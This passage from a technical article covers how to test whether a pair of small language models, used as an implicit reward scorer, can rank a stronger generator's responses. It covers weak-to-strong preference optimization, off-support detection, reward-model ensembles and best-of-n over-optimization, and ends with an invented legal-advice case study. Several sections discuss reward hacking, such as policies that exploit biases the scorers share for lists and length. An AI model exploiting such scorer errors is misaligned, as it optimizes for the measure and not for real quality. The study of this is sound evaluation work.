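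Pairs can be worse scorers than explicit reward models even when there is no stronger generator. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9 to 10.1 per cent. The model then wrote eight answers to each prompt in a new set, a scorer picked the best and worst, and another round of DPO followed. After two such rounds, the win rate was 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward model as the scorer and 13.9 per cent with an explicit one.

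The candidates came from a model that had started as the pair's own tuned member, so their text should have been fairly familiar, at least in the first round. Yet the implicit scorer added only 1.0 point to the explicit scorer's 3.8. A poor result with a strong generator therefore does not by itself show that the generator's strength was the cause.

### Training on the ratio itself

A strong model can also learn from the pair's numerical score instead of from labels. In a preliminary experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained two larger models on film reviews by reinforcement learning, using the score from their GPT-2 pair as the reward. The larger models exceeded the tuned GPT-2's gold score of 4.6 and learned faster when they received the reward every few tokens instead of once at the end. Reinforcement learning can optimize for the pair's score much more strongly than best-of-n sampling can,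 and the gold score measured only sentiment, so it would not have shown a decline in other qualities.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, avoid this pursuit of ever higher scores. They train the strong model on a fixed set of responses so that its own change from before training matches the small pair's. For each response, the loss is

(1/|y|) · (γ log(π_strong(y | x)/π_start(y | x)) − s(x, y))²

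where π_start is the strong model before training, |y| is the number of tokens and s is the pair's log-ratio score. The loss is zero when the strong model's log-ratio equals s/γ. In one experiment Zhu and colleagues set γ = 0.1, so the strong model should change ten times as much as the small one did. An error of 2 nats in the pair's score then becomes an error of 20 nats in the strong model's target.

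The formula comes from the same optimum as DPO, with the pair's score as the reward and π_start as the reference, but the loss leaves out the normalising constant. That constant cancels in DPO but not here, because each response has its own target. Leaving it out can therefore shift all the targets for a prompt up or down.

The main advantage of Zhu and colleagues' method here is that it uses existing responses, usually the preferred ones from a preference dataset, so the pair never has to score what the strong model writes. An error that happens to raise a response's score is also not favored, because the method does not look for the highest score. Such errors still affect the loss, which squares them and so gives large ones more weight. If the strong model were perfectly correct, an error of 10.8 nats in the pair's score would add 29 times as much to the loss as an error of 2 nats.

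Zhu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2 models, using a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models to train a 7-billion-parameter model. In a simple case with an exact gold score, summaries earned a reward if their length was between 20 and 30. The larger model learned this from the pair about as well as a model trained directly on the reward. On Anthropic's dialogues, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the larger model did better than a 7-billion-parameter model trained directly with DPO. They had tried five values of β for the DPO model.

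The gap in capability between the small and large models was widest on general instructions. Before its preference tuning, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct had an Arena-Hard win rate of 2.4 per cent. Zhu and colleagues report that training with guidance from this weak model raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate from 39.7 to 49.6 per cent. Both models belong to the same family, so a change in one is more likely to suit the other. The Arena-Hard figures are again raw win rates, so longer answers may explain part of the increase.

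## How to test whether a pair can judge a given generator

A pair's accuracy on a public benchmark doesn't show whether it can rank a particular generator's responses, so a developer has to test it on that generator's text. The table lists five checks in order of increasing effort.

| Check | Requires | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability under both small models | Text from the generator and the pair | Text unlike the pair's own | Bad text that is easy to predict |
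| Clipping the largest token terms | Nothing more | Rankings that depend on a few tokens | Small errors spread over many tokens |
| Comparing independent pairs | At least one more pair | Errors that differ between pairs | Errors that all the pairs share |
| Accuracy on the generator's responses | Gold labels for about 800 comparisons per group | Poor ranking of improbable text | Rare errors among the highest scores |
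| Gold score against n | Gold scores for selected responses | Harm from selection | Harm at larger n or on other prompts |

The first three checks can give reasons to distrust a pair, but only the two with gold labels can show that it works.

### Improbability under both small models

The generator and both small models answer the same prompts. The developer computes the average negative log-probability per token of each response, −(1/|y|) log π(y | x), under both the tuned and the untuned model. The small models' own answers give the usual range. A response from the generator is off-support if its value is far above that range under both models.

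A response inside the range may still be bad or unfamiliar. For example, a response that repeats the same paragraph five times is highly probable under both small models. But an excellent answer may be improbable under both because neither could have written it.

Researchers first documented the problem in image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow needed 3.46 bits per colour value to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers, which were absent from its training data. The log-likelihood of a house-number photograph was therefore about 2,300 nats higher on average. PixelCNN, which predicts each value from earlier ones much as a language model does, also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods.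 *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that likelihood fell as an image's complexity rose. It attributes the effect to the simplicity of the images and corrects for it with an estimate of each image's complexity.

For text, the cause is visible in the algebra. The average improbability of a generator g's responses under a small model π is

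E_g[−log π] = H(g) + KL(g ‖ π)

where H(g) is the generator's entropy, the average of −log g over its own responses. Suppose the small model's own answers average 2 nats per token. A generator that varies its wording little, with an entropy of 0.8 nats per token, could diverge from the small model by 1.2 nats per token and still average exactly 2. Over 300 tokens that is a divergence of 360 nats, yet the responses look ordinary. If the generator's log-probabilities are available, subtracting its entropy gives the divergence directly.

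It also helps to treat unusually low improbability as a warning. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is more likely to produce 100 heads in a row than any other single sequence, but a typical run of 100 tosses contains about ten tails. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose checking whether likelihoods fall within the model's usual range, a check that detected unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. In the example above, though, the generator's average equals the small model's own, so this test would not flag it either.

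Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found a similar weakness in text. They trained a model to summarise BBC articles and measured the perplexity of its summaries, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Summaries of CNN or Daily Mail articles had higher perplexity than summaries of BBC articles only 42.4 per cent of the time, so perplexity was worse than guessing at identifying the unfamiliar source. It also became a poorer guide to quality, as its rank correlation with human ratings weakened from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on dialogues. This model was assessing its own output, whereas a pair assesses another model's.

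The model's internal representations worked much better. Ren and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors of a summary's tokens into one vector w and computed

(w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of such vectors over the training summaries. They then subtracted the same kind of distance from summaries of general web text. On the measure where perplexity reached 42.4 per cent, the result reached 95.8. A developer could fit this distance to the responses in a pair's preference data. It would show how closely an answer resembles those the raters judged, though not whether the answer is right.

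### How much depends on a few tokens

The same log-probabilities also show whether a few large terms dominate the score. If the signs of the token terms are random, the variance of their sum is the sum of their squares, so a useful measure is the largest terms' share of the sum of squares. For example, if a response has 295 terms of magnitude 0.2 nats and five of magnitude 3.4, the five largest make up 22 per cent of the total magnitude but 83 per cent of the sum of squares.

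The developer then clips the terms at several limits, such as 1, 2 and 4 nats, and counts how often the best-of-16 winner changes. Some winners will change because two candidates were nearly tied, so the developer also does the count on the tuned model's own responses as a baseline. If clipping at 2 nats changes the winner for 10 per cent of prompts with the tuned model's responses and 50 per cent with the generator's, the rankings of the generator's responses depend heavily on extreme terms. Reading the tokens that produce those terms is worthwhile because some causes, such as half-finished words or a missing end-of-response marker, are easy to fix.

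A ranking can also stay the same after clipping and still be wrong. In the earlier legal analysis example, each of 400 tokens was shifted by 0.02 nats, and clipping at 1 nat leaves the full error of 8 nats. A changed winner doesn't prove an error either, since some large terms reflect what the model learned in tuning. No one appears to have published measurements of how concentrated these scores are on a strong generator's text, so there is no standard threshold for this check.

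### Agreement between independent pairs

*RewardUQ* (2026) reports that ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. The evidence here comes from explicit reward models, but the reasoning also applies to pairs. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. The three-billion-parameter reward models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on familiar Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

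Averaging five of these models helped. A larger reward model trained on the same data rated the selected summaries above the generator's ordinary ones 90.0 per cent of the time when the five had different pretraining, 87.3 per cent when they shared it, and 85.3 per cent on average when a single model made the selection.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) applied much stronger selection, with up to 12,500 candidates per prompt and a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the gold score. Its five small reward models differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, selecting by the average of the five scores led to over-optimization, but selecting by the lowest score, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance, did not.

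Before combining pairs, a developer has to put their scores on a common scale, because each pair has its own β and its own offset for every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues note that arbitrary offsets make a minimum or a median meaningless. For ready-made pairs, one can take each pair's scores for a prompt's candidates, subtract their average, and divide by their spread.

Agreement says nothing about errors that all the pairs share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Let each of J judges have the error c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and the uⱼ are independent. Then

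variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The common error c does not appear in the second line, and you can move any amount from c into the true quality without changing any score. If every pair favours bulleted lists, you cannot tell from the scores alone whether lists are better or all the pairs are mistaken.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw such shared errors when they trained a model against an ensemble. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data but roughly half of the trained model's answers, and the ensemble's members rewarded the increase. Summaries doubled in length in the same way.

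In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four reward models together reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have. In the earlier model with s = 1 and t = 3, choosing the best of 16 with one scorer gained 0.56. Four independent scorers would raise that gain to 0.98, but four scorers equivalent to 1.5 independent ones would raise it only to 0.67.

Cheap ensembles share more than their training data. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three outputs on one shared network gave gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. The nearest equivalent for pairs is to tune the same untuned model several times. The difference between two such pairs' scores is

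s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y) = log π⋆₁(y | x) − log π⋆₂(y | x)

The comparison no longer includes the untuned model's probabilities, so it cannot detect errors in them. For example, it would miss the earlier case in which the untuned model's smoothing share produced a term of 10.8 nats.

Pairs from different families with different preference data are better, but even they are not fully independent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that language models' errors on reasoning problems had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors. Agreement between pairs is therefore only weak evidence that their scores are accurate, though strong disagreement is a good reason to distrust them.

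### Accuracy on the generator's own responses

The generator writes two responses to each prompt, a trusted judge marks the better one, and the developer counts how often the pair gives that response the higher score. The two responses should have similar lengths, say within 10 per cent. The developer then groups the comparisons by how improbable the less probable response is, so that the overall average does not hide a failure on off-support text.

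Every comparison must be between responses to the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab describe an audit by Landesberg (2026) in which much of the overall correlation between a judge's scores and the labels came from differences between prompts. The correlation therefore greatly overstated how useful the judge was for choosing among four responses.

To tell an accuracy of 55 per cent from 50, the standard formula gives

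N = (1.960 · √(0.50 · 0.50) + 0.842 · √(0.55 · 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 783

A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs 783 comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55 per cent, and 1,047 for a 90 per cent chance. These figures assume one comparison per prompt, independent results and correct labels. If groups are tested separately, each needs 783 comparisons for an 80 per cent chance. Detecting a difference between 60 per cent accuracy in one group and 55 per cent in another, with the same chance, takes about 1,530 comparisons in each.

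Wrong labels increase the required sample size, N. Coste and colleagues report that human raters typically agree with each other 60 to 75 per cent of the time. If two raters agree 75 per cent of the time and err independently at the same rate, each is wrong in about 15 per cent of cases. A pair with a true accuracy of 55 per cent then agrees with a single rater only 53.5 per cent of the time, and N doubles to about 1,570.

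Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, give a reason to doubt that the test responses must come from the generator. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, used each in turn as the gold scorer, and measured how well the others' accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n sampling. The rank correlation was 0.64 when the test responses came from the generator itself, 0.68 to 0.70 when they came from three other models, and 0.75 on RewardBench's original responses. However, all the reward models started from the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct that served as the generator, so there was no gap in strength between writer and scorer. They were also looking for the test set that best ranks ten scorers, whereas finding out whether one pair beats guessing on a generator's improbable text requires testing the pair on that text.

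The prompts mattered more in their study. Accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, while accuracy on other subjects correlated at most at 0.34. They found that, for a fixed number of labelled responses, more responses per prompt generally predicted the results better than more prompts did. But comparisons that share a prompt are not independent, so a developer who uses more responses per prompt needs more than 783 comparisons.

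A pair's accuracy may be lower on improbable text because the comparisons are harder. If the generator's improbable answers are all excellent, the two answers in each comparison may be nearly equal in quality, and any judge would find them hard to rank. Running a second judge on the same comparisons helps to distinguish a weak pair from a difficult set.

### Gold score against the number of candidates

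*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every pair of responses correctly is also the best possible scorer for best-of-n sampling. When a scorer makes mistakes, its best-of-n performance depends on where they occur. In the earlier example, where 1 candidate in 100 has a very large scoring error, only 2 per cent of random comparisons include such a candidate. Accuracy therefore falls only from 75.0 to 74.5 per cent, a drop that would take nearly 60,000 comparisons to detect. Yet the same errors removed almost all the gain from choosing among 256 candidates.

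Wen and colleagues saw similar differences in practice. Strong selection hardly lowered quality when one reward model was the gold score, but lowered it for nearly every scorer when another was, although accuracies were similar. On RMGAP, the benchmark of differing styles, the best reward models reached about 70 per cent accuracy in pairwise comparisons but picked the best of four responses only about 49 per cent of the time.

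The direct test is to plot an over-optimization curve for this pair and this generator. If gold scores are cheap, the generator can write N candidates per prompt and the developer can score them all. Number the candidates from 1 for the lowest pair score to N for the highest. Candidate i wins a random draw of n if the other n − 1 all rank below it, which has probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

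where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected result for every n up to N from one set of responses. If gold scores are expensive, it is enough to label the winners among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates, which takes at most four labels per prompt. For chunk-level beam search, the developer has to run the search itself at several settings, because its choices among partial responses do not appear in a test of finished ones.

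The curve is only an average over the prompts tested. Afrin and Shihab derive a formal guarantee, a bound on the selected response's error, but with 80 labelled prompts the bound was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 labelled prompts.

### Gold labels for a generator stronger than its judges

For some tasks, labeling an answer does not require the ability to write it. Evaluators can check a program with tests, a calculation against a known result, and a formal proof with a proof checker. In other fields, specialists with enough time and access to sources can often verify individual claims in an answer they could not have written.

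A developer can also create labels by inserting a known error into a sound response and testing whether the pair scores the original higher. This covers only the errors someone thought to insert. Inserting an error also changes the wording, so for a fair test the developer makes a harmless edit of the same size to the original.

For open-ended work, people usually use a stronger model as judge in place of an answer key, but such judges may disagree. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A pair could therefore look accurate when checked against one of these judges and worse than guessing when checked against the other.

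When every pair is measured against the same imperfect judge, that judge's mistakes also enter every pair's measured error and look exactly like an error the pairs share. Using two judges with independent mistakes would remove this distortion. Independence is most plausible when the judges work differently, as an exact check and a language model do. If neither specialists nor automatic checks can establish which response is better, no one can show that the pair ranks the responses correctly, however well it does on the checks that don't use labels.

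### An invented case

Suppose a tenants' advice service wants to use a ready-made pair of seven-billion-parameter models to choose among 16 answers from a much stronger generator. The service has 3,000 past questions and a group of housing lawyers who can label answers. All the figures are invented.

On these questions, 90 per cent of the small models' own answers average between 1.6 and 2.5 nats per token. For 2,050 questions, most of the generator's answers fall in that range. For 850, most fall above it, usually because they work through conflicting statutes. For the remaining 100, most fall below it because they copy long passages from the question. The service excludes these 100 questions.

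Initially, clipping at 2 nats changes the winner for a fifth of the questions. Most of these changes involve answers that were cut off at the length limit and so lack the end-of-response marker. The service raises the limit and repeats the check. It then compares the pair with a second pair from another family, has the lawyers label 800 comparisons in each group, and measures the gain from selection on 300 questions per group. Gains are in standard deviations of the generator's answers to a question, with a standard error of about 0.08.

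| | Familiar answers | Improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Winner changes after clipping | 7% | 9% |
| Second pair picks the same winner | 38% | 41% |
| Accuracy against lawyers | 64% | 52% |
| Gain, best of 4 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Gain, best of 16 | 0.71 | −0.12 |
| Gain, best of 64 | 0.52 | −0.27 |

Clipping and the second pair show almost no difference between the groups, because the error is spread over many tokens and both pairs share it. The lawyers' labels reveal that both pairs favour improbable answers that open with a confident summary. With 800 comparisons, the 95 per cent interval for the pair's accuracy on the improbable group runs from about 48.5 to 55.5 per cent, so it is at best slightly better than guessing.

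If errors are normally distributed, an accuracy of 64 per cent in the familiar group implies gains of 0.44, 0.75 and 1.00. The first two are close to the measured gains, but the third is almost twice the measured 0.52. The service can therefore use the pair for familiar answers with 16 candidates, but not with 64.

The service has three options for the improbable group. One is to abstain, which means returning one ordinary response from the generator without using the score. Abstaining is justified when nothing better is available and either accuracy is indistinguishable from 50 per cent or the gold curve fails to rise. Discarding only the improbable candidates is a different policy and could lose the best answers. To choose the cut-off, the service can make the kind of plot used by Ren and colleagues, which shows how the average quality of the remaining outputs changes as the share of abstentions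 increases.

Tuning the pair on the generator's text makes sense when the pair ranks familiar answers well, as it does here, and the lawyers can label perhaps a thousand more comparisons. The experiment with Hamiltonian cycles shows that this many can be enough even for very improbable responses, although legal arguments are much less uniform than lists of ten points. The service would have to repeat the last two checks on questions it kept out of the tuning. If accuracy stays near 50 per cent, the small models probably cannot represent the difference between a good and a bad answer, and more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help.

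Replacing the pair makes sense if another judge does clearly better on the same comparisons at an acceptable cost. Suppose an explicit reward model ranks 488 of the 800 improbable comparisons correctly, or 61 per cent, against the pair's 416. If exactly one judge is right in 300 comparisons, the explicit model is right in 186 of those and the pair in 114, a difference of more than four standard errors. The service would then plot the explicit model's gold curve too before using the model for this group. The service would also need new labels whenever the generator changes, because a new version may write answers that are improbable in other ways.
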